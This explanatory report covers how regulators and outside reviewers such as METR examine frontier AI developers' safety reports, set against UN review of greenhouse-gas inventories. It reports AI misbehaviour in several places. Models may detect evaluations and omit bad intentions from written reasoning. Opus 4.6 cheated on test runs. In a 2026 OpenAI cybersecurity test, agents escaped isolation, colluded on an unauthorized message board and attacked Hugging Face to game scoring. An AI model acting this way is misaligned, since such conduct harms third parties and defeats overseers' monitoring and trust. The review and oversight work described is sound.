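# How regulators review frontier AI developers' reports, 2024 to 2026

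## What do frontier developers report to regulators, and what counts as reviewing a report?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024 they have had to send safety information about those models to public authorities. The US Commerce Department was the first to require this, under an executive order that the White House has since rescinded. The European Union followed with its AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies it covers, usually based on training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which lawmakers treat as a rough measure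 of its capability.

In all three places, officials start with a document that the developer wrote about its own product. Lawmakers specified in some detail what the document should contain, but it is much harder to establish what officials do with it once they open it.

### Why regulators start from the developer's own account

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier developers hold the fullest information about what their models can do and what could go wrong. Before release, nobody else can use a new model without the developer's permission. The developer chooses which tests to run and has all the results, including those it leaves out of the write-up. It also employs many of the people who know how to interpret them. Not much of this information reached the public at the time. The report cites a 2024 index that scored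 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them.

A regulator can't easily avoid this problem by running a standard test, the way a car regulator can buy a car and crash it into a wall using a published method. Bommasani and colleagues found no common standard for measuring how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do, and they describe evidence that models can often detect an evaluation. When a model does detect one, the test may understate the harm the model could do in ordinary use.

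Developers' knowledge is also incomplete, because the technology is new and spreading fast, and they don't foresee everything that others will do with a model. A report can therefore mislead because the company left something out or because the company didn't know it. An official who checks only whether the developer was candid will miss the second problem.

### Four kinds of submission

The simplest submission is a notice that a model exists or that a company is training one. A fuller submission describes the model's risks and safeguards. In the EU, this is a Model Report under a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers also answer regulators' questions and file incident reports after something goes wrong.

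Several offices receive frontier developers' reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, ran the 2024 reporting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, now deals with developers voluntarily. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports.

| Submission | EU | Washington | California |
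|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model | AI Office | BIS in 2024; no legal duty now | No state office; the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Account of risks and safeguards | AI Office | BIS in 2024; now CAISI, if the developer chooses | Mostly the public; Cal OES for risks from the developer's internal use |
| Incident report | AI Office | No AI-specific duty | Cal OES |
| Answer to a question | AI Office | BIS in 2024; now CAISI, if the developer chooses | Most likely the attorney general, who enforces SB 53 |

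These documents give a reviewer very different amounts to examine. A notice contains a fact or two. An incident report describes what happened and usually includes a theory of why, and it may be due before anyone is sure of either. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill that became SB 53 put the deadline at 15 days. The account of risks and safeguards contains an argument from test results to a conclusion such as "this model is safe enough to release", and the conclusion can fail to follow even when every number is correct.

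### Six steps from receipt to published finding

Suppose a developer reports that its new model would not seriously help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its evidence is a small trial with volunteers and the model's score on a set of exam questions. A regulator could do any of six things with that report.

1. Receipt. The office logs the report and stores it.
2. Check for completeness. An official confirms that the report came on time and that it has all the required parts, including the one on biological weapons.
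3. Written questions. The office asks how many volunteers took part, say, and whether the testers had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. The developer replies.
4. Examination of the evidence. Someone who understands such trials works out whether the results support the conclusion, and records a judgement. With twelve volunteers, the trial may have been too small to detect even a large effect.
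5. Independent test. People from outside the company run the model and see for themselves.
6. Published finding. The regulator states in public what it concluded about the report or the developer.

In a technical review, qualified people examine whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusions, put written questions to the developer and record a judgement. No report contains everything, so an examiner who can't ask questions is left judging how well the developer writes. Without a record, nobody, including the regulator's own staff, can later tell what the examiner decided. A written question about a missing page contributes to a review only if the answer helps someone weigh the evidence.

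Receiving a report plainly isn't reviewing it. Checking that it is complete isn't review either, although it can look like it. The official in the example learns that the report has a section on biological weapons, but not whether anything in that section is correct.

An independent test is very valuable, but it examines the model, and the testers may never have read the report. Such a test can catch a false score, but it can't check other claims that reports contain, such as who inside the company can copy the model or whether the developer would notice an intruder. In a technical review, by contrast, the examiner can spot a bad inference from true numbers but may still have to trust the numbers themselves.

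Publication is also separate from review. A regulator can review a report thoroughly without publishing anything, and it can publish a finding, such as that a developer filed late, without any review.

### How UN experts review a greenhouse gas inventory

Climate officials have worked with self-reported figures for decades, and their procedure is public. A country estimates its emissions source by source, combining data on activity (such as how much coal its power stations burned) with emission factors (such as how much carbon dioxide each tonne gives off). It sends the inventory to UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. Under UNFCCC's 2014 *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, which apply to developed countries, the secretariat begins with a completeness check. It checks whether the inventory arrived on time, whether the tables cover every required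 gas and year, and whether the country has explained any gaps. The secretariat also flags figures that look odd beside earlier years or other countries' data, and the country can comment on the draft results.

Then a team of outside experts reviews the report. None of them may be a national of the country under review, and that country may not have nominated or funded them. They send questions about two weeks before the review week, and they examine whether the country applied the agreed calculation methods, how it chose its emission factors and whether it missed a source. If they visit the country, they also trace the records from the raw data to the reported estimate. UNOSD, the UN Office for Sustainable Development, presents a case from the newer reviews under the Paris Agreement, in which Andorra had not estimated the uncertainty in its emission trends. During the review, Andorra showed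 the experts the database behind its uncertainty calculations and said it already planned to improve the analysis. The experts assessed the database and still recommended that Andorra estimate and report the missing figures. Under the 2014 guidelines, if a country leaves questions unanswered and withholds the data needed for the assessment, the team must assume that it did not follow the reporting rules and write that in the review report.

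The team presents its provisional findings at the end of the week, drafts a report, receives the country's comments and writes a final version. If the two sides can't agree, the country's explanation can go into a separate section. The secretariat publishes the report with any written comments from the country, and the timetable allows 20 weeks for all this. The UNFCCC rules for the Paris Agreement keep the sequence of questions, draft, comments and publication, add a review of the country's progress on its climate target, and allow up to twelve months. Experts are not allowed to judge whether the target is adequate. One team reviewed Portugal's submission in Lisbon from 23 to 27 March 2026, and the result is public as UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Portugal. The experts don't measure emissions themselves at any stage, so the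 procedure has every step on the list above except the independent test.

### "Trust but verify"

The principle most often used to describe California's approach comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report recommended that government draw on what developers know about their own technology and make sure that someone independent can check their claims. It grew out of a request Governor Gavin Newsom made in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to advise the state on how to govern the technology. Their working group published its final report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill.

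The case for checking developers' reports rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. But the argument applies to any company that profits from a product and also holds most of the evidence about its dangers, even if it acts in good faith. Checking is harder for AI in one respect, because outside scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without any company's permission but can't study an unreleased model that way.

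Proposals differ on who should verify developers' reports. Bommasani and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers and third parties, namely auditors and outside researchers with legal protection for their work. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's own team, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. But the value of an outside test depends on how long the testers had the model, how much access they had, whether the developer paid them and what they may disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, gives government a larger role, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and the law empowering public bodies to verify the claims.

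"Verify" could mean a technical review or an independent test, and a government could use the word for much less than either. Reviews also differ in what they check a report against. UN experts check an inventory against calculation methods that countries have agreed on. The California State Assembly analysis describes a bill that sets no particular standard for developers' disclosures and requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. Anyone reviewing such an explanation has to judge the argument on its merits, which takes more expertise than comparing it with a manual.

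### Why confidentiality makes review hard to see

Developers have decent reasons to keep parts of their reports secret. A precise account of how a safeguard fails would help people defeat it, and competitors could use details of how a company trains its models. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers can share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk if government keeps it secure. That seems right, and confidential reports should give the regulator more detail than any public document would.

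The regulator's staff may be the only people outside the company who see a confidential report, so if they don't read it closely, there may be no one else outside the company who can. Journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify a technology's harms, partly because governments have limited resources, so Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize public disclosure.

From outside, a confidential review looks the same as no review. If an office receives a long risk report in March and has published nothing about it by December, its experts may have sent three rounds of questions and been satisfied, one official may have skimmed the summary, or nobody may have opened the file. The lack of a public record therefore can't show that no review took place. An office's legal power to demand documents is weak evidence that a review did take place, because the office may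 not have used it. Better evidence would be the office's own count of the questions it has sent, a document from an enforcement case, or a developer's description of being questioned, though developers have an incentive to mention the reviews that went well.

A regulator can keep a report's contents confidential and still disclose that it reviewed the report. In the UN procedure, a country can mark data as confidential if it explains why. The experts may then use the data but not disclose it, even after the review ends, and the review report is still published. The secretariat also publishes a running tally. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) reports that by 30 September 2025, countries had submitted 110 reports under the Paris rules, and expert teams had completed 40 reviews and had 10 more in progress. Only 11 review reports had been published by then, so the public could see that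 most completed reviews had no published report yet. An AI regulator could publish the same four numbers without revealing the contents of any developer's report.

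## What does a technical review of a developer's report look like?

Reviewers of frontier AI safety reports have no agreed manual like the one UNFCCC's experts use for greenhouse gas inventories. But some outsiders have published detailed accounts of how they examined developers' claims. The most detailed accounts cited here come from METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do. METR isn't a regulator and can't force a company to answer, but a regulator with similar staff and the same documents could review reports the same way.

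### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk", roughly the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models at the time was very low. It described the exercise as practice for duties that the company might later take on under its own safety policy. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

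The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process almost week by week. It began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and the redacted version it planned to publish. The team also received the draft internal review, unredacted samples from earlier tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that one model fell below an internal danger threshold. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing group, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of the model.

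METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one, with a brief explanation. One was that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the model's test results were misleading. Another was that Anthropic hadn't withheld anything a researcher would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to its own employees, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

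Follow-up questions covered five topics, including how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. One question led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Models like these write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training has penalized a model for writing down incriminating thoughts, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that its intentions are good. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model to leave such thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. An official checking only for completeness would not have found this error, because the report already had a section that addressed the subject.

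METR graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It sorted its objections by severity. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion, a "significant" one added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a "critical" one probably would overturn it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

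METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company could infer from the model's written reasoning. METR thought the model might have learned to pursue a bad aim, or to recognize that it was being tested, without writing this down. If so, Anthropic's behavioral tests would be less reassuring than the company believed. METR still considered this unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities.

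### Two reviews in 2026

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. It then reviewed one section of a broader Anthropic risk report. The section assessed whether the same model could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous developments.

| | 2025 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
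|---|---|---|---|
| Start of review to publication | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | February 11 to March 12, 2026 | March 6 to May 8, 2026 |
| Confidential material | Full report, internal review, test samples, answers to a checklist, one interview | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results, material from the previous review |
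| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but relied on evidence from outside the report |
| Not public | Details of training and data filtering, checklist answers | Five passages, private answers | Much of the underlying evidence |

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR then wrote a second review of the revised report, dropping two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

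METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. I'd expect a good examiner to draw both conclusions, but METR could have drawn neither without Anthropic's private answer.

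METR also used its own evidence. While measuring the model's abilities, its staff had found 19 test runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, though they warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous. They used this and other misbehavior to argue that Anthropic's assessment could have missed similar problems. Their other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that evidence.

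Much of Anthropic's case about the model's limits rested on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But the company had disclosed in a separate public document about the model that five of the 16 first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

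METR examined the survey more closely in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and it found several problems:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, which may have nudged them towards lower answers.
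- Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied higher risk.
- One of those five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted the answer as a no.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that risk is very low. It still agreed with that conclusion, because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of research. METR (2026) recommends that readers start with the original review, which covers the report as METR received it, rather than the updated one, which assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result. The most useful part of the review is its criticism of the evidence, which a regulator would lose by recording only that METR "agrees that risk is very low".

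The reviewers also read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the Opus 4.6 report. They judged whether the stated reason for each redaction was accurate, whether secrecy was reasonable, and whether the missing text mattered to their disagreements. They found that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would tell the public little more about the risk, although they thought the company could release some information from one of them. In 2025 they had persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of some redacted material. Readers can't check these judgements, but they know that someone outside the company has read the missing text.

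Anthropic hasn't made outside review a fixed requirement. Its 2026 policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should at least request one next time.

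### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After an incident, an outsider has to establish what happened before judging anyone's explanation of it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on August 26. Two outside research organizations published their own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The AI Office has questioned OpenAI about the incident, and California is investigating it.

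The outside investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test's scoring system operated rather than stealing the answers.

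Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. An account this detailed gives outsiders something to compare with OpenAI's own report, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

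The investigation had narrow limits, though. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered June 26 to July 13, but the count of 1,200 agents covers only July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI itself defined as the incident. OpenAI could also redact the published version. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

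METR has since called for deeper investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. Quick investigations would still give the public the basic facts sooner. Three people on a short visit can learn a lot about what a group of agents did in one week, but finding out why their training produced that behavior takes much more work.

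### Grading from public documents

Anyone can grade what a developer has published, without an invitation or a confidentiality agreement. In an early attempt in 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared companies' existing practices with the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. This kind of comparison can show which measures a company has already described in public and which would be new to it, but not whether the company does what it has described. A company that publishes detailed documents may therefore look better than one with stronger safety practices.

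Close reading of public documents can still turn up problems. Anyone who compared Anthropic's two public accounts of its employee survey could have noticed that five people had changed their answers. Journalists at The Next Web noticed that Anthropic had rewritten one of its thresholds for dangerous weapons capabilities. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give threat actors significant help, but reported that they don't meet the new threshold. Someone who read only the latest report might not realize that the threshold had changed.

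But readers of the public documents could not have known that one of the five employees never answered the question, because Anthropic disclosed that only in its correspondence with METR. They also could not have known of the mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025. Public grading works best for finding contradictions and missing commitments, and it lets people compare many companies at once. It is a poor way to find errors in evidence that a company has summarized but not released.

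### Are reviewers independent if the developer chooses them?

The main objection to confidential reviews is that the developer controls them. Anthropic decides which outsiders see the unredacted text of its reports. A company can choose a lenient reviewer, and reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review. For greenhouse gas inventories, the UN's rules on who may serve as a reviewer prevent much of this.

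METR's defenders can point out that it publicly said Anthropic's evidence didn't support one of the company's main conclusions, and that it exposed a misreported survey result. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and it disclosed the change. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if the company had vetoed it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

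Reviewers also have a practical reason to work with the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, ranks assessments by their independence and puts self-assessment at the bottom, but it also points out that direct access to an organization and its systems can make an assessment more thorough (CDT, 2025). An outsider with no relationship to Anthropic would have been more independent than METR but would probably have missed the errors that came out in private correspondence.

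These replies are fairly convincing on bias, but they don't solve the problem of dependence on the developer. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with surveyed employees, and in 2025 it interviewed one person. A company that carefully kept its false answers consistent might well have passed the review. The developer also decides which reports to open to review, and it can stop at any time.

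METR has tried to reduce that control. Participating companies had no right to approve the publication of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI that companies use internally. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but cautioned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Participation was still voluntary, whereas a regulator with the legal power to demand documents can examine an unwilling developer.

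## What did the US Commerce Department do with the reports it required in 2024?

In October 2024, the US Commerce Department announced that companies had reported their test results and training plans, but it didn't say who had read the reports or what the readers had concluded. Since January, it had used the Defense Production Act to compel frontier developers to answer questions about their models, whereas METR relied on volunteers. Commerce sent out one survey and proposed a permanent reporting scheme before a new president rescinded the executive order behind both.

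### What the executive order required

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

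That description is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet. Until Commerce worked out its own technical definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to report three things:

- Training activity, both current and planned, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
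- Who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission.
- The results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, along with whatever the company had done in response.

Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

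The reporting duty was due to start after 90 days, but the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The first reviewers would therefore have had no NIST guidelines to compare the tests with.

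A federal agency typically needs authority from Congress to issue regulations (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). To require the reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information needed to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. It also allows him to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, which are much stronger powers than sending a questionnaire.

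### The survey of January 2024

BIS, the part of Commerce best known for export controls, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told reporters the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", The Independent reported. Both were describing a plan, because BIS had only just started to collect the data.

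A later comment by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group whose members include AI developers, indicates some of the survey's contents. SIIA (2024) discussed questions about general performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, "pauses" in development or deployment, and the role of external evaluators. It wanted BIS to allow more open-ended, explanatory answers to certain questions, which suggests that the form left limited room for them. If so, the answers would have been harder to review, because a few fixed choices can hide a lot of detail, as METR found with Anthropic's employee survey.

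The clearest official account of the responses is the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It reports that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. It does not give the number of companies or quote any findings about them.

In September 2024, BIS published an estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. The estimate isn't a count of survey responses, because BIS also surveyed companies that were only planning to develop such models. BIS noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so it is unclear which models the red-team results covered. Companies may have reported tests of smaller models or of new, unreleased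 ones.

It is also unclear who read the answers. The contact for the later rule worked in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. BIS's industry surveys mostly cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, and the agency conducts them at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Specialists from one of those agencies, or the US AI Safety Institute, could have helped with the AI survey. The institute was also part of Commerce and was testing models under voluntary agreements with two developers. But Commerce listed the survey and the institute's tests as separate achievements and didn't mention any exchange between them.

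Commerce has documented only that it received the reports. Raimondo's promise to review the data is weak evidence that a review followed, because she made it before the answers came in. An audit by the department's inspector general or by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, would be the natural way to find out more. BIS could also have published a summary. Its earlier industry surveys typically led to long written assessments, according to Bullock, and one of them, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence.

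### How BIS planned to make reporting permanent

On September 9, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule that would turn the single January survey into regular reporting. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a "pilot". The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register two days later, and the public had until October 11 to comment.

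Suppose that a company expected in spring to start training a very large model in August. Under the proposal, the process would have gone like this:

1. By April 15 the company emails BIS a notice of everything relevant that it plans to do until October 15. Further notices are due on July 15, October 15 and January 15.
2. BIS sends back detailed questions. These must cover training activity, weights, red-team results and other information about safety or national security, but BIS can add other topics.
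3. The company has 30 calendar days to answer.
4. If something is missing, BIS asks for a corrected version within 14 days, and it can keep asking until the submission is complete.
5. If an answer is unclear, BIS sends clarification questions. The company has seven days to reply but can request more time.
6. If the company later has nothing to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters and can then stop.

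BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and explained how to count operations toward it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which BIS would count as two operations. Without such a convention, two companies could train identical models and report totals that differed by a factor of two, with only one above the threshold. SIIA still wanted more consistency and recommended a method that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on. BIS would use a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

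A company that ignored the notification duty could face an order to produce the information or criminal prosecution, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). BIS would treat everything companies submitted as confidential. Section 705 bars officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

The first three steps of the sequence set out earlier (receipt, a check for completeness and written questions) have an obvious place in the proposal. However, the questions in the proposal's second step are mostly the reporting form. An examiner who doubted an answer would have used the clarification questions, and seven days is a short time to answer a hard one. A company that had to investigate before answering, as Anthropic did when METR asked about training pressure, would probably have needed the extension.

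BIS set four kinds of deadline for companies but none for its own work. It didn't explain how its staff would decide whether a test supported a company's claims, or whether they would record their judgement or share it with the company. It also didn't set out a procedure for using the inspection powers in the Defense Production Act or for running its own tests on a model. BIS may have had procedures for these tasks in internal manuals. But the rule would have given companies no right to have their evidence reviewed, and the public would have had no way to tell whether a review had happened.

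BIS said it wanted the information because it expected military equipment and cybersecurity products to incorporate these models, and the government needed to know which were reliable and secure enough for that use. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, in case the government had to invest in countermeasures or make sure developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. The proposal would not have let BIS delay a model's release, whatever a developer reported. But BIS would have had to weigh the evidence at some point to use the information as it intended, because officials can't decide whether a model is reliable enough for a weapons system by checking that a form is complete.

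### Could BIS have handled the answers?

SIIA, a trade group, warned that the breadth of the questions could produce an overwhelming volume of data and make the information less valuable to BIS. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), another trade group, argued that quarterly reports would force the agency to review large amounts of information quickly. It proposed reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

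These groups had an interest in fewer reports, and volume seems to have been the smaller problem. Fifteen companies would have sent at most 60 quarterly notices a year. BIS estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) called the estimate too low because companies would need input from their computing, testing, forecasting and legal teams. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a modest team could have read the reports.

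Judging the reported information would have been harder. SIIA pointed out that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage, and that popular benchmarks were imperfect proxies that companies could game. It argued that BIS should therefore consult industry and refine its questions over time. These problems are also a good reason to want examiners who can tell a weak test from a strong one, but the proposal didn't describe the expertise BIS would use. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, expected regular reporting to teach the agency's staff what to ask for and what the answers meant. That seems plausible, but only if the same people kept reading reports for several years.

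Several supporters of the rule worried more that BIS would hear only from the companies. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, asked for a confidential channel through which employees could share information important to national defense. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a similar channel that outside parties could use too. Either channel would have given BIS information to check a developer's account against. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, suggested extra reports between the regular ones whenever something significant and unexpected occurred.

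Other commenters thought BIS would be asking the wrong companies. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that training compute is a poor measure of risk, because a rule based on it could miss a capable model trained with less compute and cover a harmless one. She preferred thresholds based on performance. But nobody can measure a model's performance before it is trained, and BIS wanted notice up to six months ahead. Omaar also pointed out that it is often unclear who "owns" the weights in open-source projects, where many people may contribute to a model informally.

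Security was a more practical worry, because companies would be telling BIS how they protected their most valuable property, and under the proposal they were to submit their notices by email. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately offers little protection once an attacker has access to the inbox. The trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

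### The dispute over legal authority

The most fundamental objection was that BIS should not run the scheme at all. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and asked BIS to withdraw it. As Bullock summarizes the group's view, the Act is an emergency law that the government shouldn't use in ordinary times for purposes not directly related to defense production. Continuous reporting was a new use of the Act. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries.

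Bullock thought this was a reasonable complaint about policy but a weak legal argument. Nothing in section 705 limits surveys to a single round. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

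He also doubted that anyone would sue, since the challenger would probably have to be a company covered by the rule. By his account, the developers who commented accepted the principle of mandatory reporting. Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information.

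The legal basis had another weakness because the next president could cancel an executive order with a signature. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. A statute would have resolved the objection about authority and survived a change of president. In October 2024, Bullock expected the requirements to last unless the next administration changed course.

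### What happened to the rule and the data

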